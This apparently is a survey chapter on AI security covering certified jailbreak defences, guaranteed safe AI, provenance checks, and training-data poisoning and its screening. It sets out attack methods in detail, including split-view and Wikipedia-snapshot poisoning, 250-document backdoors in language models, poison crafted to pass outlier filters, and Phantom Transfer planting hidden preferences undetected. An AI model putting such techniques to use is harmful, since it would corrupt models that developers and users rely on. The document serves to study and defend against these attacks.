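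According to Kaulen and colleagues, the annual verification contest now includes a benchmark in which every property is false, so any reported proof points to a bug in the verifier. This is a good way to find errors, but a verifier that passes may still have others.

Some errors arise before the verifier starts. Developers usually export a network to another file format for verification, and *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the exported copy can differ from the original, for example in how it pads the edges of an image. The proof then applies to the copy rather than to the network in use. *TorchLean* instead defines the network once in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and uses that definition to run, train and verify it. External verifiers can still do the searching, but Lean checks their results against the definition. This greatly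 reduces the amount of software that users have to trust. The proof does not cover the fast GPU routines, however, so the gap that Szász and colleagues exploited remains on most practical hardware.

### Certificates for language models

Smoothing can work on text if random word changes replace Gaussian noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, on sorting news articles into four topics. The full certificate covered correct sorting for 84.7% of articles against one edited token, 60.3% against three and 14.5% against five. An attacker who can rewrite a sentence can easily make more than five edits.

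For chatbots, the property to be guaranteed is usually that the model refuses a harmful request. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes SmoothLLM, which changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always stops working once at least k characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a probability estimated from two known attacks. The new bound is more realistic, but it would not cover a jailbreak that tolerates character changes better than those two, which an adaptive attacker could write.

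Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, make no assumption about the attack. They hide all but k of the N tokens in a user's prompt, chosen at random, ask Llama 3 whether the remainder looks harmful, and repeat this to get a vote. (The original Llama 3 models have 8 and 70 billion parameters.) If an attacker has replaced r tokens, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

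P₀ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In tests, the method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%.

The certificate is less convincing than the test result because the paper's condition appears to be too weak. It requires the winning side's lead in the vote to exceed 1 − 2P₀, where P₀ is the share of samples that contain no replaced token. But the attacker might change the verdict on every sample that does contain one, and each change takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the lead should have to exceed 2(1 − P₀). If each sample shows 5 of 20 tokens and the attacker has replaced 2 of the 20, P₀ is 0.55 and the attacker could change up to 45% of the votes. The printed condition would certify any majority, even 60%, but a safe certificate would need a majority of about 95%.

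Certified prompt filters have a simpler argument. The basic version of one such filter, erase-and-check, has a short proof, although Cheng and colleagues describe the method as merely empirical. The filter checks the whole prompt, then rechecks it with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. It blocks the prompt if any version looks harmful. If the filter catches a harmful request without a suffix, it must also catch that request followed by any suffix of up to d tokens, because one of the shortened versions is the request itself. The guarantee doesn't cover a request that the filter misses without the suffix, and a persuasive rewording counts as a new request. The extra checks can also block more harmless prompts.

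Statistical certificates work for models of any size because they require only the model's answers. The tester defines a way of generating prompts, draws a random sample and computes an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. If 1,000 independent prompts produce no failures, the true rate for that distribution is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The same calculation gave the 2.3% limit for Anthropic's browser test. These certificates are useful for comparing models, but they don't bound the success rate of deliberate attacks, because attackers don't draw their prompts from the tester's distribution.

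As of late 2026, the published guarantees for language models cover either behaviour when a few tokens are edited or added, or average behaviour over prompts the tester chose. Most concern a single label, such as a topic or a refusal. A long answer or an agent's series of actions is much harder to certify, partly because someone would first have to define which answers or actions count as safe.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

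In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious goal, which they called guaranteed safe AI. Under their proposal, an advanced system should come with a mathematical model of the world it acts on, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a proof that its actions will meet the specification, at least with high probability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this work in its agenda, along with turning learned skills into verified code and assembling systems from smaller verified parts. The argument for the programme is that testing is not enough. Attackers have repeatedly broken defences that had passed every earlier test, and even one failure of a powerful enough system might be unacceptable.

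Critics answer that nobody can specify the world well enough. Proving that an agent's email will do no harm would require a model of how the recipient will react and a definition of harm that holds in cases its writers never considered. Learned models of the world don't remove this difficulty. Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that accurate prediction alone does not show that such a model is safe to plan with. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) lists plans that the model predicts to be safe but that are unsafe when a robot carries them out, and warns that a corrupted world model can become a lasting source of poisoned data.

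Proponents can reply that a world model need not be complete, because it can allow cautiously for a range of outcomes and a monitor can stop the system when reality departs from the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that keep measuring and correcting such departures. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) writes the model as a readable program so people can check whether it is coherent. But a coherent program can still describe the world incorrectly, and a monitor helps only if it detects the departure in time.

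The two sides disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. For two aircraft, physics provides a good model and a minimum distance is a usable specification, so the programme looks realistic. For a general assistant, the critics currently have the stronger argument, since even the Singapore agenda describes world models with formal guarantees as challenging to construct.

A more modest approach is to verify the software around the AI model instead of the model itself. *Containment Verification* (2026) assumes that the model may request any action, and proves that the software between the model and the outside world still enforces a stated policy. A jailbreak or backdoor cannot invalidate the proof, because the proof does not rely on the model's behaviour. The policy could forbid payments above a set limit, for example, but it could not easily forbid misleading emails, because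 the software would have to interpret their meaning. Users must also trust that every real action passes through the verified software.

### What AI provers have changed

AI systems can now prove difficult theorems and write programs with machine-checked proofs, which raises the question of whether they could do the same for neural networks. They have already made verifiers such as Vibecheck easier to build. The software around a network should benefit too, because its code follows rules that a person or an AI can state and reason about.

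There is less sign that the range of networks anyone can verify is changing. Vibecheck competed on the same small networks as its rivals, and George and colleagues do not credit an AI prover with any of their results. Large networks are usually hard to verify because their parameters come from training and follow no plan that a proof could use, rather than because a key insight is missing. Verifiers therefore have to bound millions of units and split the cases where the bounds are too loose. AI may find better bounds or better ways to choose the splits, and it could help design networks, like LipNeXt-2B, that are easy to certify from the start. But unless such methods spread to language models, a better prover will mostly strengthen the software around those models.

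## Checking where data and models came from

Verifying a finished model does not reveal whether someone tampered with the data it learned from. Integrity checks look for tampering earlier, by comparing each file with a record of what its publisher released. They stop an attacker from swapping files on the way from publisher to developer, but like hardware attestation, they miss any poison already in the files when the publisher made the record.

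### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

A cryptographic hash, the kind of fingerprint that measured boot records, also works for data. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash under a standard function such as SHA-256. A developer who has the publisher's hash can therefore check a downloaded file by computing its hash and comparing the two.

The hash has to come from a trustworthy source, because if an attacker can replace both the file and its published hash, the attacker's file will pass the check. To guard against this, the publisher can digitally sign the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key's holder signed that exact file. Sigstore, a widely used framework for signing software, also ties each signature to an online login and records it in a public log, as *Sentry* (2025) describes. A publisher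 who watches the log can notice a signature they never made.

A provenance record combines these pieces into a history. Each processing step adds a signed statement containing the hashes of its input files, a description of the step, and the hash of the result. An investigator can start from a finished model and follow the hashes back to the dataset, and then to the original sources.

### One dataset from collection to training

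Suppose a company trains an image model on a public list of captioned web images. The table shows the data's path from the web to the finished model.

| Step | Integrity check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| A curator collects image addresses and captions | Hash every image | Poison already on the page |
| The curator publishes the list | Sign the list, including the hashes | Anything signed by a dishonest curator or a thief with the key |
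| The company downloads the images | Recompute each hash and discard mismatches | Poison that the curator hashed |
| The company crops and resizes them | Store each result as a new, signed entry | Malicious changes by authorised staff |
| Training starts | Verify the stored data and stop if the check fails | Poison with a valid signature |
| Training ends | Sign a record of the data, program and model | A false record, unless hardware attests to the run |
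| A customer downloads the model | Verify the developer's signature | Any backdoor from training |

Most of these checks appear in data-security guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with two other US agencies and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK (NSA, 2025). Developers often skip the third step, and researchers have measured what an attacker could do as a result.

### Expired domains

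Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images would be expensive and could break copyright or privacy law. The images at those addresses can change after the list is made. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called split-view poisoning, in which the attacker buys an expired domain from the list and serves different images from the ones the curator saw.

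The team examined ten datasets in 2022. For each, they calculated what share of the images an attacker could control by spending $10,000 on expired domains. They also bought six expired domains per dataset and counted attempts to download the whole dataset. The table gives their lower estimates for six of the ten.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $10,000 | Downloads per month |
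|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.02% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.15% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.06% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.15% | 33 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.11% | 29 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.48% | 15 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Older datasets are generally easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed. But even the newer COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker with a $10,000 budget could have bought control of 0.15% of its images. Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned an error message to every request.

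An attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions, which are part of the published list. To test whether this protects the dataset, Carlini and colleagues replaced some of the images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. They replaced only images with suitable captions on domains that were cheap to buy. With 1,000 replaced images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they made the model mislabel a chosen picture for 60% of their targets. In a second test, they chose harmless pictures and got a safety filter to flag 90% of them as sexual content.

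They also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none. The closest match was a domain dealer who answered every image request with an advertisement.

### Edits timed to snapshots

Developers train models on snapshots of Wikipedia. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a page just before Wikipedia copies it for a snapshot. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but the edit stays in the snapshot even if they remove it from the page minutes later.

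In 2022, English Wikipedia made snapshots twice a month, copying its articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when a given article would be copied to within about 30 minutes. From 18 months of past edits, they estimated that about a third of reversions take more than an hour. They combined these results and concluded that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot. Across 35 other languages, the share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and most were easier to poison than English.

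The team calculated the 6.5% figure without editing any pages. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts, so an attacker is unlikely to reach that share. But the estimate allows only one attempt per article, and an attacker targeting a few particular pages could try again.

The team proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, so that attackers would not know when to edit them. Editors took an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism, so if the copying lasted 24 hours, an edit made at a random time would have only about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of ending up in the snapshot. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back and apply corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits removed from 50% to 90%. Neither remedy would stop an edit that looks reasonable to a human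 editor, or one on a page that hardly anyone watches. Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the problem before the team published, and the NSA guidance still recommended both changes in May 2025.

### The good data that hashes reject

Hashes stop split-view poisoning completely if the curator hashed clean images and the developer discards every mismatch. But websites often resize or recompress their images, which changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original images of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and downloaded the set again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million images still online, most of which had probably changed for harmless reasons.

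Some of those losses matter less than others. In PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs, about half of the surviving images had changed, and a face classifier could identify only 46.8% of the changed ones. Many were of little use for training because they had become placeholders or no longer matched the coordinates that marked the face. In FaceScrub, a similar set, the classifier still identified 88.2% of the changed images, so the check would have rejected mostly good data.

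A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the good images. But researchers have shown that attackers can make a different image with the same perceptual hash, so it gives less protection.

By the time the 2023 study appeared, six of the ten datasets had added SHA-256 hashes, including LAION-400M and both Conceptual sets in the table. PubFig and FaceScrub already had them. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests they logged, but the check is optional. Optional checks can go unused, as they mostly did with PubFig and FaceScrub. Among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified the hashes.

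Hashes added after a dataset's release can also miss earlier poisoning. Nobody had kept the original LAION-400M images, according to Carlini and colleagues, so its hashes were probably computed from a later download. They protect against changes made after that download, but any image poisoned before it would pass the check.

### Signing models

Developers who start from a ready-made model need the same assurance about its weights. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for signing models. The publisher's program hashes every file in the release, puts the hashes in a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). One signature can therefore cover the weights, settings, tokenizer and datasets. Publishers can sign with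 their company's existing keys or with Sigstore.

NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, have adopted the format, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). But a signature is useful only if someone verifies it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking at download is still manual. A tool that Red Hat distributes can check signatures automatically before a model starts, but only for programs that an administrator has marked. Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download the certificate for the check from the same catalogue as the model and its signature. An attacker who controlled the catalogue could replace all three without users noticing, unless they had another way to confirm the certificate.

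Figures from before the standard suggest that voluntary signing spreads slowly. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) noted that the site didn't publish its users' public keys. Outsiders had to trust the site's "verified" label instead of checking the signatures themselves.

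Publishers often sign only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and settings that tell a program how to use a model. People tend to treat these as editable and leave them unsigned. The attack fails if the publisher signs the whole release and the user verifies it each time the model runs.

The largest gap may be that many people never run the signed files. To fit a model on an ordinary computer, they download a compressed copy, usually made by a third party, that stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face. The original weights and other inputs were available for 148 of them. But none recorded the compiler and settings needed to repeat the compression and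 get an identical file, partly because the file format has no place for them.

Repeating the compression and comparing hashes is a better check on a compressed copy than its maker's signature, because a signature on a backdoored copy would be just as valid. Liu and Tsai tried this with eight files from four repositories. They could not reproduce any of the files in a popular 4-bit format from the published information alone. After they worked out two missing settings, seven of the eight files matched exactly on a standard PC processor. They also found one compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality, so publishers could easily fix most of this problem. The test proves only that nobody tampered with the compression. If the original weights contain a backdoor, the rebuilt copy will contain it too, and the hashes will match.

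### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program so users can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An AI bill of materials adds datasets, base models and training details. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues extended SPDX, an international standard for these lists, to cover AI, and describe how they did so in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025).

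Few public models come with enough information to fill in an AI bill of materials. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. Only 39% of the bills named any dataset, and only 0.2% had more than a placeholder description.

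The tool probably accounts for some of the missing information. It left several fields, such as intended use, empty for every model, which suggests that it can't find that information even where it exists. It also gives every model 20 points for basic fields that are always present. The dataset figure is more informative, but it overstates what is known for security purposes, because naming a dataset doesn't prove that the developer used it or show which version they downloaded. Erfan and colleagues mention newer tools, such as AIBoMGen, that write a signed bill during training and include hashes of the data. That would be much better evidence than a bill put together afterwards from a web page.

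### What the national agencies recommend

The NSA guidance recommends that organisations hash their data, have each person sign the changes they make, and log every change in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. It also suggests that buyers require suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. A supplier can certify this honestly and still pass on compromised data that nobody has discovered, which is the more important risk.

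In October 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and seven partner agencies followed with guidance on the AI supply chain. They ask organisations to require a bill of materials and to keep a register of the model versions they have tested and approved. They state that hashes and signatures do not reveal changes made before publication. The guidance reports that attackers are already poisoning training data, but it describes no specific cases. Both documents are advice, and neither includes figures on how many organisations follow it.

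The agencies offer the least help with web crawls, which supply most of the text for large language models. A curator can hash the images on a list, but a web crawl has no trusted original version to compare with. In autumn 2022, one crawl by Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies much of the public web, collected 3.15 billion pages, including 1.3 billion at addresses it had never visited. An attacker can publish their own pages and wait for the crawler, without tampering with existing ones. The NSA guidance suggests trusting only content that appears on many separate sites, which would throw away most rare material. It also advises organisations that can't check the data properly not to use web crawls for now, but a developer of a large language model could hardly do without them.

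Filtering a crawl can help an attacker whose pages pass the filter, because those pages become a larger share of the data. Carlini and colleagues calculated that one megabyte of poisoned text would make up 0.00000025% of Common Crawl. In CC-100, a smaller dataset made from the crawl, the same text would make up 0.0012% of the English part and 9.1% of the part in Oromo, a language of East Africa.

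### A few hundred documents

The less poison an attacker needs, the more an incomplete check matters. The NSA guidance advises developers to add clean data until the poison is outnumbered and the model "forgets" it. Five months later, Souly and colleagues published the backdoor experiments in which 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested. Those results cast serious doubt on the NSA's advice.

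The 72 models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and learned from between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens of text. The team trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and double that amount, to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times with different random choices.

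The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, which the team could measure during training with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, and 250 or 500 poisoned documents produced a rise of over 200 by the end of training. The backdoor appeared at about the same stage of training in all the models, even though the largest had by then read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

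In a second set of experiments, the team took an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, partway through its training, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed somewhat more of them when many appeared in the same batch, perhaps because it then made fewer separate adjustments towards the new behaviour.

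When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with harmful requests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public service.

Further training on clean text after the poisoning gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. The team did not test whether backdoors from early training survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. More complicated behaviour, such as an agent misusing its tools in certain situations, may take more poisoned examples to implant.

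### How complete a provenance system has to be

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the largest model's 260 billion training tokens equal about 155 million documents of that length. A provenance system that verified 99.99% of them would leave around 15,500 unchecked, about 60 times the 250 that the attack needed. To leave fewer than 250, it would have to verify about 99.9998%. If 250 documents are also enough for larger models, which Souly and colleagues did not test, the required coverage gets closer to 100% as training sets grow.

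This calculation assumes that the attacker can fill the unchecked part, which is hard if those documents come from thousands of unrelated sites. But it can also understate the risk. An attacker who knows which sources a developer verifies will target the others, and the verified documents may contain poison as well. Souly and colleagues estimate that the 6.5% of Wikipedia from the snapshot study would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training set for language models. That is roughly 1,700 times the share of poison that worked on their largest model, and all of it would come from an official snapshot with a correct hash.

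Provenance records still help with investigations. If a developer learns that a domain changed hands two years ago, good records will show which documents have come from it since then and which models were trained on them. Without records, the developer would have to search the whole collection or retrain without knowing what to leave out.

Checking where data came from does more to prevent attacks when the contributors are few and known. Companies often buy fine-tuning examples from contractors, and can require each person to sign their work. An attacker then has to join the contractor's staff or steal a key, and either way leaves evidence. A signature on a web page would show only that some stranger published the page, so developers have to judge crawled documents by their content.

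## Screening training data for poison

Data screening examines the content of training data and removes items that look poisoned, regardless of who supplied them. Screening web text has to be automatic, because no team can read 155 million documents. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, calls full screening by experts impractical and prohibitively expensive. An automatic method works only if poisoned items differ measurably from clean ones, and an attacker who knows which difference the method measures can try to remove that difference.

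### Removing outliers

The simplest approach treats poison as an anomaly. Poisoned items must differ from clean ones if they are to change what the model learns, so discarding the most unusual items should discard the poison. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe how this works for a classifier. The defender gives every training item an anomaly score, discards the highest-scoring 5% of each class, and trains on the rest. They tested five scores:

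- the item's distance from the average of its class
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages
- the loss on the item of a model trained on all the data
- how far the item lies outside the few directions in which the data vary most
- the distance to the item's fifth-nearest neighbour

All five defences assume that poisoned examples lie far from clean data. This was true of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, none of which got past the defences. It is less true of backdoors, because a photograph with one altered pixel is still close to clean photographs by most measures.

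### Activation clustering

A network trained on poisoned images has learned to respond to the trigger, so its activations may reveal what the pixels do not. In Gu and colleagues' road-sign attack, for example, the network gives marked stop signs the same label as real speed-limit signs, but for a different reason. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for that difference as follows:

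1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training item through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Take one class at a time, compress each item's activations to about ten numbers, and split the items into two clusters.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is needed because the clustering algorithm splits every class in two, including clean ones. Cluster size is one clue, because in the tests poison nearly always fell into a small cluster of its own, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30. A more reliable check is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to label the items left out. If it puts most of them in another class, such as stop signs, they are probably poison.

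With 10% of the data poisoned, the method correctly classified 99.97% of handwritten digits as poisoned or clean. Clustering the raw pixels instead classified only 58.6% correctly. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs, or on film reviews where the trigger was a signature at the end of the text. It assumes that poison makes up less than half of a class and that its activations differ clearly from those of clean data. The second assumption can fail when the trigger is subtle. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single altered pixel in CIFAR-10 images, which leaves the two groups poorly separated.

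### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also start from a network trained on the untrusted data, but they rank the items in each class instead of clustering them. Let R(x_i) be the list of activations, or features, for item i, and R̄ the average over the class. The defender subtracts R̄ from every list and finds the top singular direction v, the direction in which the centred features vary most. Each item's score is its squared projection on that direction:

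τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)²

The defender drops the items with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

To see why this can work, suppose that clean features have a variance of 1 in every direction, and that 10% of a class is poison whose average lies 10 units from the clean average. The gap between the groups adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9 to the variance along the line joining their averages, so v points along that line. The class average lies 1 unit from the clean average and 9 from the poisoned one. A typical clean item therefore scores around 1 or 2, and a typical poisoned item around 80.

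If only 0.1% of the class is poison, the same gap adds 0.1 to the variance, and ordinary variation can easily hide it. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups if their averages are at least σ√(6/q) apart, where q is the poisoned share and σ² is the largest variance within either group. That distance is about 8σ when 10% of the class is poison and 77σ when 0.1% is. For the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, it would be roughly 1,900σ. Detection may still succeed at smaller distances, but the method is better suited to large amounts of poison.

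On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small trigger to a class of 5,000. One round of removal left between 0 and 57 of the poisoned images. After retraining, the trigger rarely worked, and its success rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate on a network trained without the poison.

The defender has to guess how many images are poisoned. Because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, the algorithm removes 1.5 times the guessed number from every class. With a correct guess of 250, it would discard about 3,500 clean images, or 7% of the dataset. This did little harm in the experiments, where accuracy on clean images stayed at 92% to 93%. Researchers still adapt the method to new uses. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, applies it to finding backdoors in the training data of models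 that process program code.

### Word counts and language-model judges

The examples used to fine-tune a chatbot have no classes to compare, so defenders look at the text itself. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, test two filters of this kind. The first compares how often each word w appears in the suspect dataset S and in a reference dataset R:

ratio(w) = f_S(w) / (f_R(w) + 1/N)

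Here f is the word's share of all words and N is the size of the reference dataset. The added 1/N prevents division by zero. The filter discards every item that contains a word with a ratio above a threshold, which the team set to discard about 5% of a known clean dataset. The filter relies on poison repeating words that are rare in clean text, such as a made-up trigger word.

The second filter is a language model acting as a judge. It reads up to 1,000 random items, describes any suspicious themes, then flags matching items across the whole dataset. This assumes that a reader could recognise the poison and that the first sample contains enough of it. If 250 documents out of 155 million were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 0.16% chance of including any of them.

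The team also gave both filters information that few real defenders would have. The judge got a full description of the attack, and the word filter got a clean version of the same dataset to use as a reference.

### Detection and false alarms

Draganov and colleagues first tried their filters on a clean dataset and on other researchers' attacks to make sure the filters were reasonable. Each cell in the table gives the share of poison detected, then the share of clean items wrongly flagged.

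| Dataset | Help given to the filter | Word frequency | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, concise answers | None | No poison; 3.6% | No poison; 7.8% |
| Backdoor with an odd trigger word | None | 100%; 0.0% | 100%; 6.0% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt a Hitler persona | Full | 100%; 0% | 100%; 0.07% |
| Backdoor hidden in items about Israeli dishes | Full | 0%; 0% | 100%; 0% |

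Screening therefore works well against poison with a visible mark, and the judge can find some poison that word counts miss. But in most of these tests, the filter was set up to look for the kind of poison used.

False alarms matter more as datasets grow. At a false-alarm rate of 7.8%, the judge would discard about 12 million clean documents out of 155 million. Even at 0.07%, it would flag more than 100,000 clean documents to find 250 poisoned ones. A developer with text to spare could delete every flagged document, but people could not realistically check them all.

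In fields with accepted facts, defenders can check claims against those facts instead of looking for odd text. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, compares medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The same researchers had found that replacing 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation made a model more likely to produce harmful text. According to the trade report *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, the check could catch around nine-tenths of harmful content. It examines the model's answers, not its training data, so the poison stays in the model and the check has to run on every answer. It also needs a complete, up-to-date graph, and it would not help with poison that changes a model's opinions or plants a backdoor in its code.

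### Poison built to pass the filter

Koh and colleagues then designed poison to get past all five of their outlier tests. The first of their two ideas was to place poisoned items close together. An item with five near-copies beside it has a close fifth-nearest neighbour, however far the group lies from everything else. A tight group also pulls the model and the main directions of the data towards itself, which lowers the group's scores on two of the other tests.

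The team proved that crowding the poison together need not weaken it. For common two-class linear models, copies of just two distinct items, one in each class, can do whatever a varied set of the same size could. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

The second idea was aimed at the two tests based on class averages. A small amount of poison hardly moves an average, so the attacker can work out in advance which items the defender will accept. The attacker can then search for the most damaging items, using the sanitiser's rules as constraints.

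With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, despite the defences. The attacker had unusual advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data and the test set, and the models were linear classifiers. A person might also have noticed the poison, since word counts that pass every test may not match any sentence a human would write. But outlier removal assumes that poisoned items look abnormal, and the results show that an attacker who plans them as a group can make each one look normal.

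Chen and colleagues expected their method to be harder to evade, because an attacker would have to control the activations of a network that the defender had not yet trained. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) casts doubt on this by testing poisoned images with no visible trigger against spectral signatures, a defence that depends on the same kind of activations. The poisoned class contained 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the defence flagged 135. For most pairs of classes it found no poisoned images, and at best it found almost half of them, even though the defender knew which class to search. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) makes the general point that screening by distance, whether in the raw data or in the network's features, is easy to break once attackers optimise their poison to avoid it.

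Filters that judge each item separately can also miss harmful information spread across many items. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and reject datasets with too many harmful examples. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, got past such a check at OpenAI with examples that were all harmless individually. The harmful information was in the pattern of ordinary wording across many examples, so checking each one alone could not reveal it. The fine-tuned GPT-4o then answered at least 98% of new harmful multiple-choice questions correctly, and at least 82% even when the team's own monitors inspected every exchange.

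That result concerns customers misusing a model, but Davies and colleagues warn that poisoning of pretraining data could work the same way and would be even harder to find, because there is too much data to compare in groups. Their claim covers only filters that examine one item at a time. When Draganov and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with harmless questions and told a judge the exact code, the judge removed all 1,035 encoded examples in each attack and kept all 1,035 clean ones. The difficulty for a real defender is knowing that a code exists and what it is.

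### Subliminal learning and Phantom Transfer

A language model can pass on a preference to another model through unrelated text, an effect called subliminal learning. In the best-known example, researchers gave one model a preference for owls and had it write strings of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The effect almost disappeared when the two models came from different families, which seemed to make it less useful to attackers.

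*Phantom Transfer* removed that limit. Draganov and colleagues asked a "teacher" model with a hidden preference to answer everyday questions as briefly as possible, then deleted any answer that hinted at the preference. The remaining answers were short and ordinary, such as a temperature conversion or a definition. "Student" models trained on them became more concise, as a developer would expect, but most also acquired the teacher's preference. The team tested four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom) with two teachers and four students. When asked to name a favourite religion, president, leader or country, the students named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% after training on clean data.

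The main filters found almost none of the poison. The word-frequency test flagged between 4.1% and 5.4% of the poisoned items. The judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% when given the target and details of how the attack worked, and at most 1.2% without those details. On the clean dataset, the word-frequency test had flagged 3.6% of items and the judge, without those details, had flagged 7.8%, so the filters barely distinguished poison from clean data.

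The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named each target after training on data that had been through each defence. After training on clean data, the figure was 0% for all four targets.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Remove a random 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, with help | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
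| Judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Judge, with help | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
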